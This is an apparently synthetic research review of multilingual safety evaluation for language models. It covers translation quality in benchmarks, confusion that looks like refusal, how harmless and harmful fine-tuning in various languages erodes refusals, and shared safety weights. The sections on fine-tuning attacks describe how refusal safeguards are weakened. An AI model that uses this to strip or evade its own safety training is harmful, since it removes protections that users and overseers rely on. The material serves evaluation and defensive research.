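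Human translation didn't remove every error. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, had native speakers rate all 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions. They rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, about 11% in all. In one case, a request about stealing a car had become one about warming up a car. The English source has problems too. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 requests as benign or mostly harmless, perhaps because the first sentence of a conversation can lose the context that made it harmful. A fine-tuned model that answers more of those 45 may just be over-refusing less.

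XSafety, a larger set, has 2,800 requests in each of ten languages. According to *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), its makers machine-translated the requests and had professionals proofread them twice, and more than 99% of a 10% sample passed inspection. According to *All Languages Matter* (2023), they had already removed sentences tied to Chinese culture from their source material. This makes the requests easier to translate but leaves out harms specific to a place. The same paper warns that translated sentences may not represent harm in the other languages' cultures.

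Another approach is to collect text that people wrote in the target language. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines such text with translations, for a total of about 45,000 entries in 12 languages, including Hungarian, Serbian and Malay. The native text came from forums, social media and other online sources, and two safety classifiers selected the harmful material. If those classifiers work less well in Malay than in English, they could miss the subtler Malay examples, which are part of the reason for collecting native text.

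To translate the English material, Ning and colleagues had a language model check draft translations for accuracy, local fit and preserved harmful intent, and revise the weak ones. People then reviewed the results. In samples, plain translation by a language model had errors in 71% of the Bengali entries and 36% of the Malay ones. After the full procedure, the rates were 12% and 3%. The samples came from adapted text, where a correct but foreign-sounding sentence may count as an error, so the 71% doesn't mean that most of the Bengali was unintelligible.

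LinguaSafe's headline scores average a model's rate of unsafe replies with its performance on multiple-choice questions about which content is harmful, so they aren't compliance rates. A developer using the set for a regression test would need to separate out the part in which the model replies to requests directly. The set also includes harmless borderline questions, which can reveal over-refusal.

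Oppong and colleagues made LoDNA, a set that allows direct comparison between translation and local adaptation. They machine-translated requests from Do-Not-Answer, an English collection, into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and native speakers corrected the results. The same native speakers, all co-authors of the paper, then rewrote each literal version as people in their community would naturally phrase it, keeping the harmful intent. They reviewed one another's work and settled disagreements by discussion.

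Localizing the requests made little difference to the models' internal activations. Oppong and colleagues computed harmfulness directions from the literal and localized requests and found them nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996, where 1 means the same direction. Localization also didn't bring the requests closer to the English direction. Even in the best case, Swahili in Llama, the similarity to English was 0.46 with both versions.

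The two versions are similar partly because both directions start from the same average of safe prompts. The safe prompts also came from different datasets in English and in the African languages, which may have weakened the match with English. As a separate measure, Oppong and colleagues calculated how likely the models were to produce any of a list of standard refusal phrases. The average was 1.05% for literal requests and 1.15% for localized ones. This measure misses refusals that use other words, so it is a poor estimate of the refusal rate, but it gives no sign that localization changed the outcome much. The researchers avoided using a model as judge because they considered it unreliable in these languages.

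These ways of making a set suit different measurements:

| Set | Languages | How the non-English requests came about | Same requests in every language? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual SORRY-Bench | 9 | Machine translation, then native review | Yes |
| MultiJail | 10 | Translation by native speakers | Yes |
| XSafety | 10 | Machine translation, then professional proofreading | Yes |
| LinguaSafe | 12 | Native text, translation and adaptation | In part |
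| LoDNA | 4, plus English | Corrected machine translation, then local rewriting | Yes for the literal versions |

To measure a level gap, a developer needs matching requests in both languages. Otherwise, a higher rate of answered requests in Malay than in English might only mean that the Malay requests were easier to answer. Measuring erosion within Malay doesn't require English counterparts, so a regression test can use untranslated native text. Such text is less suitable for comparing erosion between languages, because erosion depends partly on how much the model refused at the start.

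### How much translation quality matters

In 2023, Deng and colleagues tested ChatGPT on machine translations of MultiJail and compared the results with those for the human translations. The average unsafe rate was 11.15% with machine translation and 10.19% with human translation.

Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, repeated the comparison on newer models in Italian, Arabic, Thai and Bengali. They looked only at the first reply, because every later message in their conversations was machine-translated. Machine translation usually gave slightly higher compliance rates in Italian, Arabic and Thai, and a lower rate in Bengali, where the gap was largest. All the differences were below five percentage points, but compliance with the English MultiJail requests was only 17.9% on the first turn, so a five-point difference would be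 more than a quarter of the English rate.

Zhang and colleagues approached the question statistically, using 1.9 million replies from 61 configurations of commercial models. They fitted a model from educational testing, where it separates the ability of a student from the difficulty of a question. Here it gives the probability that model j replies safely to request i in language L:

P(safe) = σ(α_i × [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

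The function σ turns any number into a probability. The model's general safety is θ_j, and δ_jL adjusts it for the language. The difficulty of replying safely to the request in English is β_i, the extra difficulty of the language as a whole is γ_L, and any difficulty left over for this request in this language is τ_iL. The factor α_i describes how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. A mistranslation should show up in τ_iL, since it affects one request in one language.

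Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although average τ was higher for requests with poor translations (0.582) than for those with good ones (0.125). If α is 1 and the other terms add up to 1.5, this difference lowers the chance of a safe reply from 80% to 71%. The difference hardly affects the overall results because so few translations were poor. The 1% figure comes from a set that native speakers translated, and it might not hold for unchecked Bengali translations with an error rate of 71%.

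Of the 50 combinations of request and language with the most extreme τ, six had severe mistranslations, where chance would predict about two. Even an accurate translation can change what a request tests. Native speakers examined 30 extreme cases with perfect translations, and in 12 the request involved something foreign to the culture or sounded less threatening there.

In the main results of *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, human translators increased the rate of harmful responses from 45.7% to 58.0% in isiXhosa and from 49.1% to 61.7% in isiZulu. These are increases of 12.3 and 12.7 percentage points, or 27% and 26% in relative terms. The paper's conclusion gives larger increases in the success rate of harmful conversations, 28.6% in isiXhosa and 30.6% in isiZulu.

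The figures in the conclusion are probably percentage points too, but based on fewer conversations. An appendix table covers only nine isiXhosa and eleven isiZulu conversations per model, and its averages are 74.1% and 78.8%. These are also the rates of the most successful tester in each language. Subtracting the machine-translation rates gives 28.4 and 29.7 points, close to the conclusion's figures. The rises of 12.3 and 12.7 points are the better estimates.

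Translation alone can't explain even these differences. In the automated test, a program sent a fixed series of machine-translated messages. The human testers corrected the first message, then continued the conversation themselves for up to ten messages, adapting to the model's replies. They also decided when a conversation had become harmful. Testers working in English had nothing to translate, yet they raised the harmful rate by 15.3 points, more than the testers in isiXhosa or isiZulu did. Afrikaans had the best machine translations and therefore the least to gain from human correction, but its rate rose most, by 20.0 points.

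Individual testers' success rates also varied widely, from 36.7% to 74.1% in isiXhosa and from 29.2% to 78.8% in isiZulu, so some testers did worse than the automated test. Better translation may well have helped, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of better conversation.

That largely explains why the studies disagree. Deng, Singhania and their colleagues changed only the translation, in a single message. The isiXhosa and isiZulu experiment also changed the later messages and the person labelling the outcome, and those languages have far less text online than Italian or Thai. For the languages tested, a reviewed machine translation seems good enough to estimate an average compliance rate, but there is much less evidence for languages like isiXhosa.

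### When a misunderstood request looks like a refusal

A model may fail to understand a request because the translation is bad or because the model is weak in the language. It is then unlikely to give useful help, and a judge with only two labels, harmful and not harmful, will give its confused answer the same label as a refusal.

In the single-message test of the isiXhosa and isiZulu study, annotators sorted replies into harmful, harmless and unrelated, and the mix differed clearly between languages. When they merged unrelated replies with harmless ones, the difference was no longer statistically significant, so the choice of labels can hide it. In the longer automated conversations, isiXhosa and isiZulu had the lowest rates of harmful replies but also more gibberish and irrelevant replies.

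Oppong and colleagues give an example of a reply that even a careful judge could mistake for a refusal, because it opens much like one when translated into English. Qwen 2.5 responded to a request in Twi with an apology in French, saying that the question seemed to be in Wolof and asking the user to rephrase it. Deng and colleagues saw the same problem on a larger scale in Llama 2's chat model, which had the lowest unsafe rate of the three open models they tested and many more invalid replies than the other two.

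Confusion is a smaller problem in stronger models. Zhang and colleagues checked the Grok models, which were often safer in other languages than in English, and found that only 2.2% of the replies came from misunderstanding the request. Correcting for this changed the unsafe rate by less than one percentage point. Small open models, which developers often fine-tune, are more likely to be affected.

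Fine-tuning can also raise a model's measured compliance with harmful requests by improving its grasp of the language, without making it less inclined to refuse. For example, a model might misunderstand 30% of harmful requests in Irish and give irrelevant replies, then comply with 20% of the rest, for a compliance rate of 14%. If harmless training in Irish cuts the irrelevant replies to 5% and the model still complies with 20% of the requests it understands, its compliance rate rises to 19%. The increase in harmful answers is real, but it comes from better Irish. Hawkins and colleagues raise a similar possibility for their own models, which usually started with lower compliance in the other languages than in English.

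Labeling irrelevant or unintelligible replies separately makes such cases visible. Asking harmless questions in the same language also helps, because if a model can't answer those, its failure to answer harmful ones isn't evidence that it is safe.

### Keeping the translations fixed

Translation services change over time, and a language model may translate the same sentence differently when asked twice. A developer who translates the English set again after fine-tuning is therefore changing the test as well as the model.

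The Bengali error rates from LinguaSafe show roughly how large the effect could be. Suppose that a model complies with 40% of requests in sound Bengali, both before and after fine-tuning, and that every translation error produces an irrelevant reply. The second assumption is extreme, so the result is an upper limit. With errors in 71% of the requests, measured compliance is 11.6%. If the developer then switches to an improved translation with errors in 12%, measured compliance rises to 35.2%. This 23.6-point increase would look like erosion of refusals, even though the model's compliance with sound requests hasn't changed.

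The judge and the system that translates replies into English should also stay fixed. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) recommends recording every failed translation, reporting how much of the original set each language covers, and comparing models on the same source requests where possible. For example, if 400 of 440 requests have Irish translations, a comparison with English should use only those 400.

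When a reviewer finds a bad translation in a frozen set, the developer can still correct it and run the original model again, so that the original and fine-tuned models' results both come from the corrected version. This requires keeping a copy of the original model.

Developers may also train on a fixed public set. Singhania and colleagues found that models refused 49.2% of the MultiJail requests on the first turn but only 11.6% of new requests they had asked people to write. The MultiJail requests were more direct, which may account for much of the gap, but the researchers also suspect that developers had tuned their models on the same or similar prompts. A private set that is translated once and then left unchanged avoids this problem.

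## Harmless fine-tuning data in nine languages

Hawkins and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether an English check misses refusals lost in other languages. They fine-tuned six small open models on the same harmless examples in nine languages, then measured compliance in English and in the training language. After training on Portuguese data, Gemma-3-1B showed almost exactly as much erosion of refusals in English as in Portuguese. In Gemma-3-4B, a larger model from the same family, compliance in Portuguese quadrupled while English scores mostly stayed flat or improved.

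### The experiment

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, generated the original training data, 1,000 English requests with replies, from examples in the Dolly collection. The researchers read the data to check that none of it touched on safety. Gemini then translated it into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. The first Hindi version kept so many English words that the researchers asked for everyday Hindi written entirely in Devanagari script, apart from numbers. Because every version has the same content, a difference between a model trained in Danish and one trained in Hindi can't come from the subject matter.

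The six models were Gemma-3 with 1 and 4 billion parameters, Llama-3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, and Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion. Models this small take little compute to fine-tune and can run on a phone. Hawkins and colleagues trained each model with LoRA in each of the nine languages, using three random seeds and separate runs of one and three passes through the data. This produced 6 × 9 × 3 × 2 = 324 fine-tuned models. With the six originals and 27 models trained at a milder setting, the total is 357.

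Every fine-tuned model responded to the 440 SORRY-Bench requests in English. Models fine-tuned in another language also responded to a reviewed translation of the requests in that language, which Hawkins and colleagues call local evaluation. The scores below are averages over the three seeds after one pass through the training data, when the changes were sharpest.

Before any fine-tuning, these models usually complied less in other languages than in English. Gemma-3-1B answered 30.2% of the harmful requests in English but only 17.7% in Portuguese and 16.6% in Hindi. This is the reverse of the gap Aziz and colleagues found, and the definition of a refusal may be part of the reason. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) counts a reply as compliance only if it has substantial content that helps with the request, and counts every other reply as a refusal. Aziz and colleagues' judge counted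 garbled replies as non-refusals. A small model that writes poor Hindi would therefore look safe under the *SORRY-Bench* definition but unsafe under that judge.

### The three smallest models

Hawkins and colleagues give exact compliance rates for three models and three training languages. These rates can be used to calculate erosion, D, in percentage points.

| Model | Training language | English, before → after (%) | D in English | Training language, before → after (%) | D in training language |
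|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2 → 65.5 | +35.3 | – | – |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2 → 72.0 | +41.8 | 17.7 → 60.3 | +42.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2 → 76.8 | +46.6 | 16.6 → 42.0 | +25.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5 → 38.4 | +3.9 | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5 → 49.5 | +15.0 | 13.2 → 25.8 | +12.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5 → 50.5 | +16.0 | 23.0 → 13.7 | −9.3 |
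| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2 → 69.8 | −13.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 → 72.5 | −10.7 | 65.7 → 43.0 | −22.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 → 36.5 | −46.7 | 42.3 → 4.8 | −37.5 |

Testing Gemma-3-1B in English would have revealed that fine-tuning weakened its refusals. Training on Portuguese raised compliance by 41.8 points in English and 42.6 in Portuguese. After training on Hindi, compliance rose about 21 points more in English than in Hindi. Compliance also rose steeply in both English and the training language for every other language except Irish.

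After Llama-3.2-1B was trained on Hindi data, its rate of harmful answers rose by 16 points in English but fell in Hindi. The rise is a real problem for people who use the model in English. But a developer with only Hindi-speaking users who relied on the English test might reject a model that had become no more dangerous to them.

The language of the training data also affected how much it weakened English refusals. For Llama-3.2-1B, the English examples raised English compliance by 3.9 points, while the same examples in Portuguese or Hindi raised it about four times as much. A developer who checks a dataset by training on the English version therefore can't assume that a translation will be as harmless. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a similar finding by Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) that harmless data in new languages, or even invented ones, can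 weaken a model's safety training.

Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the study, complied less after every kind of training except training on Chinese data. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning partly broke the model.

### Where the English test failed

Gemma-3-4B is the clearest case of the English test missing weaker refusals in other languages. The model's compliance with harmful English requests barely changed after training on English data and generally fell after training on other languages, which looks like an improvement. But in tests in the local language, compliance rose sharply, and the version trained in Portuguese answered four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as the original model.

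Hawkins and colleagues describe this increase only as a ratio. If compliance quadruples, D is three times the starting rate, so D would be 15 percentage points for a model that started at 5% and 45 for one that started at 15%. Both are large, but a developer deciding whether to release the model would want to know which one occurred.

Llama-3.2-3B's English compliance rose after training in any of the nine languages, but its local compliance rose only for English, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish. After training in Chinese, Danish, Greek, Irish or Tagalog, only the English test showed that refusals had weakened.

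Of the nine languages, those four (English, Portuguese, Hindi and Spanish) are the only ones that Meta's *Llama 3.2 1B* model card, which also covers the 3B version, lists as officially supported, although Hawkins and colleagues write that all the models support all nine. Chinese has far more text online than Hindi but isn't on Meta's list, and local compliance didn't rise in Chinese. Perhaps fine-tuning only increases harmful answers in a language if the model can already write useful answers in that language. The match could also be a coincidence, since Hindi is also supported in Llama-3.2-1B, and Hindi compliance fell in that model.

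### A milder training setting

These results come from unusually strong training. LoRA trains small matrices and multiplies them by a scaling factor, α/r, before adding them to the original weights. Hawkins and colleagues used a factor of 8 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, which they describe as an effective rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁴. They chose these settings to make sure the models would adapt to only 1,000 examples.

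To check whether the strong setting had caused the effect, they retrained the three smallest models with a factor of 2. The table compares D at the two settings.

| Model and training language | D in English, strong | D in English, mild | D in training language, strong | D in training language, mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, Portuguese | +41.8 | +6.6 | +42.6 | +24.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B, Hindi | +46.6 | +14.6 | +25.4 | +26.7 |
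| Llama-3.2-1B, Portuguese | +15.0 | +7.6 | +12.6 | +12.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Hindi | +16.0 | +8.5 | −9.3 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Portuguese | −10.7 | −14.6 | −22.7 | −17.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Hindi | −46.7 | −37.2 | −37.5 | −29.7 |

Hawkins and colleagues conclude that every model still changed significantly at the milder setting. This conclusion is too strong for Llama-3.2-1B trained in English, whose English compliance rose only from 34.5% to 35.0%. But the changes were large in most of the other cases.

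The English test also looks considerably less reliable after mild training. Strong Portuguese training of Gemma-3-1B eroded refusals about equally in English and Portuguese, but mild training raised compliance with harmful requests by 6.6 percentage points in English and 24.8 in Portuguese. A developer who accepts rises of up to 10 points would pass this model on the English test, even though it now answers 42.5% of harmful requests in Portuguese, up from 17.7%. The developer would also pass Llama-3.2-1B after mild Portuguese training, which raised compliance by 7.6 points in English and 12.7 in Portuguese.

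The gap between English and Portuguese is too large for a shared threshold to explain. If fine-tuning had lowered harmfulness scores equally in both languages, a 6.6-point rise in English would imply a rise of about 5 points in Portuguese, a fifth of the actual figure. The mild Portuguese training seems to have weakened refusals mainly in Portuguese, and the stronger training seems to have weakened them in English too. This is a guess based on two settings of one model. The Hindi results fit it less well, because the English figure had already worsened by 14.6 points after mild Hindi training.

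Which setting is more realistic depends on the developer's purpose. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that researchers should tie fine-tuning to a specific capability goal, because otherwise the choice of settings is arbitrary. Hawkins and colleagues trained on general instructions with no such goal, so neither factor is clearly the right one. They also didn't repeat the Gemma-3-4B experiment at the milder setting, so it's unknown whether the fourfold rise would still occur there.

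Training for three passes instead of one rarely changed the English scores much, and in several cases it lowered local compliance. After five passes, which the researchers tried in only a few settings, compliance frequently fell to zero. They attribute this to the models losing their abilities, so a compliance rate of zero can mean that a model no longer produces usable answers.

### Larger changes in two thirds of cases

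Hawkins and colleagues report that training in other languages usually has the same effect as training in English, but stronger. In two thirds of cases, local compliance rose more than English compliance did after training on English data. When English training lowered compliance, as it did mostly in the Qwen models, training in other languages often lowered it more.

This comparison uses ratios. For each model, Hawkins and colleagues divide compliance after fine-tuning by compliance before it:

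R = C after ÷ C before

For Gemma-3-1B trained and tested in English, R is 65.5 ÷ 30.2, or about 2.2. For the version trained and tested in Hindi, R is 42.0 ÷ 16.6, or about 2.5, so the increase is larger in Hindi by this measure. But the Hindi increase is smaller in percentage points, at 25.4 compared with 35.3 for English. Ratios make increases from a low starting rate look larger, and compliance in the local language usually started lower than compliance in English. The two-thirds figure would probably be smaller if it were based on percentage points.

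It also compares two different fine-tuned models, one trained on English and the other on another language, which is useful for deciding whether a safety result for English data carries over to translated data. A developer who has already trained a model on Portuguese needs to compare English and Portuguese tests of that same model. The exact rates allow this comparison for four combinations of model and language outside Qwen. With strong training, the rise was larger in the local language than in English only for Gemma-3-1B in Portuguese, by 0.8 points. With mild training, it was larger in the local language for three of the four combinations.

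### High-resource languages changed more

Hawkins and colleagues found no sign that fine-tuning does the most damage in languages with little text, and two of the models showed the opposite. One might expect the most damage there if models refuse less reliably in those languages.

They graded each language from 0 to 5 by how much data exists for it online, then calculated the rank correlation between that grade and R. The correlation would be 1 if compliance always grew more in languages with more data, and −1 if it always grew more in languages with less.

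| Model | Correlation, local test | p | Correlation, English test | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.702 | 0.035 | 0.574 | 0.106 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.225 | 0.560 | −0.113 | 0.772 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.840 | 0.005 | 0.156 | 0.689 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.615 | 0.078 | 0.240 | 0.533 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.451 | 0.224 | 0.399 | 0.288 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.305 | 0.426 | 0.563 | 0.114 |

All six local correlations are positive, and the correlation is weaker in the larger model of each family. Only two are statistically significant, and neither would be after a strict correction for the table's twelve tests, which would require p to be below about 0.004. Llama-3.2-1B comes closest, at p = 0.005. Each correlation is also based on only nine languages.

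Irish has a large influence in such a small sample. It has the lowest grade of the nine languages, and its data was much worse than the others'. For each language, native speakers reviewed about 100 translated training examples, 10% of the set, and 100 back-translated replies.

| Language | Resource grade | Inaccurate training examples (%) | Accurate back-translations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 5 | 1 | 91 |
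| Spanish | 5 | 1 | 92 |
| Portuguese | 4 | 1 | 94 |
| Hindi | 4 | 1 | 99 |
| Danish | 3 | 2 | 95 |
| Greek | 3 | 2 | 92 |
| Tagalog | 3 | 2 | 74 |
| Irish | 2 | 17 | 74 |

In Irish, 17% of the training examples were inaccurate and another 26% were only partly right. Tagalog had few inaccurate examples, but reviewers rated 39% as partly right. A model that learns garbled Irish may give fewer useful answers to harmful requests, which would lower its compliance and strengthen the correlation with resource grade. About a quarter of the back-translations from Irish and Tagalog changed the meaning of the reply, so the local scores in those languages are less reliable.

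The sample also has no languages graded 0 or 1, the grades with the least text. So the results are evidence against erosion growing steadily as resources shrink, at least among languages reasonably well represented online. They don't show how much erosion to expect in a language with almost no text.

### Better answers or fewer refusals?

A model's compliance can rise because it answers more competently, not only because it refuses less. Hawkins and colleagues looked for signs of this in several ways.

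Hawkins and colleagues first compared English compliance with scores on a shortened version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. In Gemma-3-1B, versions with higher exam scores also answered more harmful requests, so some of the rise in compliance could reflect better general performance. Llama-3.2-3B showed a weaker link in the same direction. In Llama-3.2-1B, compliance rose while exam scores fell. In the other models, compliance generally fell while exam scores rose or stayed level. They call safety "decoupled" from capability, meaning that no single relationship holds across models, though the two can still move together within one model.

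A developer therefore can't treat a stable exam score as evidence that refusals are intact. But the exam was in English, so it can't show whether Gemma-3-4B answered more harmful Portuguese requests because its Portuguese had improved. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts real text (lower is better), is more relevant here. On Wikipedia text in each training language, perplexity changed noticeably only for Irish, falling in the Gemma and Qwen models and rising in the Llama models. If a big improvement in Portuguese had caused the fourfold rise, Portuguese perplexity would probably have changed too. This suggests that the refusals themselves weakened, but the evidence is modest because a model can become much better at following instructions without predicting encyclopedia text any better.

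The researchers also tested ordinary English requests from a collection called AlpacaEval. Gemma-3-1B answered about as many of these as before, while the number of harmful requests it answered rose sharply, so it hadn't started answering more requests of every kind. The AlpacaEval requests didn't resemble harmful ones, so the test can't show whether over-refusal also fell.

Qwen3-0.6B answered fewer harmless requests as well as fewer harmful ones, so Hawkins and colleagues suspect collapse. The evidence is mixed, because the model's English perplexity improved slightly after one pass of fine-tuning, as it did in the other models. Still, SORRY-Bench counts a useless reply as a refusal, so the fall in the share of harmful Hindi requests it answered, from 42.3% to 4.8%, is not good evidence that the model became safer.

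The fall in Llama-3.2-1B's Hindi compliance may have a similar cause. The original model was already weak in Hindi. According to Meta, it scores 33.5 on a Hindi version of MMLU, where guessing among four options would give about 25. Hindi compliance also fell only with strong training, and rose by 2.3 points with mild training. However, the model's Hindi perplexity didn't change much, and a translation fault is unlikely because 99% of the Hindi back-translations were accurate.

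*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) shows how often poor answers can be mistaken for refusals. It uses an automated audit to sort several models' non-harmful replies by type. For models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, 70.1% of the non-harmful replies in English were real refusals and 23.8% were failures to produce a usable answer. In Lao, 23.3% were refusals and 71.2% were failures. These models were working with retrieved web pages, so the percentages wouldn't apply directly to SORRY-Bench. But Hawkins and colleagues' local scores have only two labels, and a similar audit of the Hindi replies would show whether Llama-3.2-1B had started refusing more or had just become worse at answering.

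### Movement in the safety direction

Hawkins and colleagues also looked inside the models for a reason why the same data had such different effects. Like Aziz and colleagues, they took the difference between average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, μ_H − μ_N, but they didn't scale it to length 1. If u is this safety direction, its drift is the change across fine-tuning:

Δu = u after fine-tuning − u before fine-tuning

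The harmful prompts were 44 English requests from SORRY-Bench, one for each topic, and the harmless ones were 44 requests from AlpacaEval. The researchers chose a layer 80% of the way through each network because fine-tuned models had usually moved furthest from the original around there. They reduced the drift vectors to two dimensions, which kept 65% to 78% of the variation, and measured how far each fine-tuned model had moved from the original.

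English training moved the safety direction the most in five of the six models, yet it often left compliance closest to its original level. In Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, versions whose safety direction moved only a little refused more English requests than before, while versions whose direction moved further were closer to the original refusal rate. In both Llama models, compliance rose most when the direction moved least. Gemma-3-1B and Qwen3-0.6B showed no consistent relationship.

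Hawkins and colleagues interpret this as a difference in how the models handle uncertainty. In their view, a small disturbance leaves the model in an unfamiliar state, where it tends to either refuse or comply, depending on its design. This explanation fits the data but doesn't predict what a new model would do, because the same amount of movement goes with more refusal in one model family and less in another.

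Distance is also a crude measure. Suppose u is (3, 4) before fine-tuning. If it becomes (3, 1), Δu is (0, −3), and the model separates harmful from harmless prompts less than before. If it becomes (3, 7), Δu is (0, 3), and the model separates them more. The distance is 3 in both cases. Hawkins and colleagues plotted the directions separately and found that English-trained models were apart from the rest, while Spanish and Portuguese models were often close together. However, they compared compliance only with distance.

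If small movements of the safety direction caused the largest rises in compliance in Llama, mild training should have produced higher English compliance in Llama-3.2-1B than strong training, because it presumably moves the direction less. It produced lower English compliance for all three training languages: 35.0% with mild training against 38.4% with strong training for English, 42.1% against 49.5% for Portuguese, and 43.0% against 50.5% for Hindi. Smaller movements may go with larger rises among models trained at the same strength, but this doesn't seem to hold generally.

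More importantly for developers, the analysis uses only English prompts. It might help explain why English compliance fell in Gemma-3-4B, but it does not measure the model's activations on harmful requests in Portuguese.

### Larger models and untested combinations

Most models that developers fine-tune for serious use have more than 4 billion parameters. In an appendix, Hawkins and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen models of 8 and 14 billion parameters after mild training in English and Hindi. The Qwen models' compliance was high before training and fell afterward, by amounts that varied with the language. Collapse is a less convincing explanation for a fall in models of this size after mild training, so the model family may also have contributed to the fall in Qwen3-0.6B's compliance.

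In Llama-3.1-8B, compliance with harmful English requests rose more after English training than after Hindi training. In Llama-3.2-1B, at the same mild setting, it rose more after Hindi training (8.5 points) than after English training (0.5 points). So the finding that translated data does more damage to English refusals doesn't hold even across two Llama models. Using results from a 1-billion-parameter model to choose which languages to test in a larger one would be risky.

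The main experiments also leave out a very common case, in which a developer trains on English data and releases the model to users of other languages. Hawkins and colleagues tested their English-trained small models only in English, and their Portuguese-trained models only in English and Portuguese, so their results don't show whether either kind of training erodes refusals in Hindi. *AI Safety Lost in Translation* gives a reason for concern, though it studied a different kind of training. It fine-tuned small models from the same three families to be safer, using English data alone or English and Italian together. The English training sometimes failed to improve safety in Italian and made some models worse.

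Finally, every SORRY-Bench request is a single message with no earlier conversation. Gemma-3-4B's English refusals looked intact after fine-tuning, but the test recorded only its first reply, so it didn't measure whether the model would still refuse if a user kept asking.

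## Training that targets refusal directly, tested across languages

English tests work best when the training data is harmful. In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2025) trained two models on harmful data in one language at a time. The models then answered far more harmful requests in all nine languages tested, including English. Training meant to add refusals also carries over between languages, but less reliably, and in one case it made models less safe.

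### Harmful data in one language

The models were Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the languages were Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Italian, Russian and Tagalog. The test requests came from MultiJail and from Aya Redteaming, a multilingual set of about 1,000 requests. A reply counted as harmful only if two automatic judges both classified it as harmful. The table gives the results in five languages after training on English data, where D is the rise in percentage points.

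| Language | Qwen, before → after (%) | D | Llama, before → after (%) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 → 50.8 | +50.8 | 1.3 → 60.0 | +58.7 |
| Italian | 6.1 → 50.2 | +44.1 | 1.0 → 58.4 | +57.4 |
| Chinese | 0.0 → 48.6 | +48.6 | 0.0 → 59.7 | +59.7 |
| Arabic | 3.4 → 42.5 | +39.1 | 0.3 → 55.2 | +54.9 |
| Bengali | 9.0 → 40.0 | +31.0 | 9.5 → 57.4 | +47.9 |

A developer who tested only in English would have rejected both models. The English test would have understated the damage by at most a point, since only Llama's Chinese figure rose more than the English one.

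Bengali had the highest compliance before training and the smallest rise in both models. Qwen's small rise may be partly because the model got worse at Bengali and gave fewer useful answers. In the preprint by Poppi and colleagues (2024), Qwen's score on a multiple-choice exam in Bengali fell from 50.5 to 42.0, while its English score rose slightly. Llama's exam scores moved by no more than 1.5 points in the five languages tested, which didn't include Bengali.

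Training on harmful data in the other eight languages also weakened refusals in every language tested. After training on Chinese data, Qwen answered more harmful requests in English than in Chinese. Poppi and colleagues suggest that English refusals may be easier to damage, or that the judges may be more sensitive in some languages than in others. Either way, testing in English would have detected the damage from Chinese data.

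They also tested a version of Llama 3.1 that an outside developer had fine-tuned on harmless Turkish instructions. It gave harmful replies to 0.9% of requests in English, 7.4% in Bengali and 2.9% in Turkish. The English and Bengali rates were slightly lower than those of the Llama model in the table. There is no Turkish figure from before the training, but the rate can't have risen by more than 2.9 points. So harmless training in a new language doesn't always weaken refusals, although it often did in the experiments by Hawkins and colleagues.

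### Do languages share the same safety weights?

Poppi and colleagues explain their results by arguing that a model stores much of its safety training in a form that doesn't depend on language. To test this, they estimated which weight changes mattered most for harmful replies in each language and kept the top 20% of weights. They then measured how much the sets for two languages overlapped:

overlap = number of weights in both sets ÷ number of weights in one set

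Two random sets of weights would overlap by 20%. In the Qwen model trained on English data, the English set shared 90.5% of its weights with the Italian set, 71.4% with the Chinese, 67.7% with the Bengali and 61.5% with the Arabic. It shared only 36.2% with a set chosen for harmless instructions. In the English-trained Llama, the English set shared 98.9% of its weights with each of the French, Hindi, Russian and Tagalog sets, and 49.5% with the set for harmless instructions.

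Some of this overlap comes from the method itself, because a weight's score depends partly on how far the weight moved during fine-tuning, which is the same for every language. This also raises the overlap for harmless instructions, so the best evidence for shared safety weights is the difference between the harmful and harmless figures. That difference was large after English training but smaller after Llama was trained on French or Hindi. In those models, overlap between languages was 67% to 71% for harmful instructions and 51% to 53% for harmless ones.

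Poppi and colleagues also tested whether the weights shared by all the languages affect behavior, by copying only those weights' fine-tuned values into the original models. Qwen's compliance rose from 0.0% to 31.7% in English and from 9.0% to 29.8% in Bengali. Across both models and the five languages in the table above, the shared weights produced 37% to 70% of the full rise. They seem to account for much of the damage, but other weights must also contribute.

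When the researchers kept these weights fixed and repeated the harmful training, they found a second set, sharing none with the first, that raised compliance by about as much. Refusal may well use the same mechanism across languages, but that mechanism doesn't seem to be located in one small, fixed part of the network.

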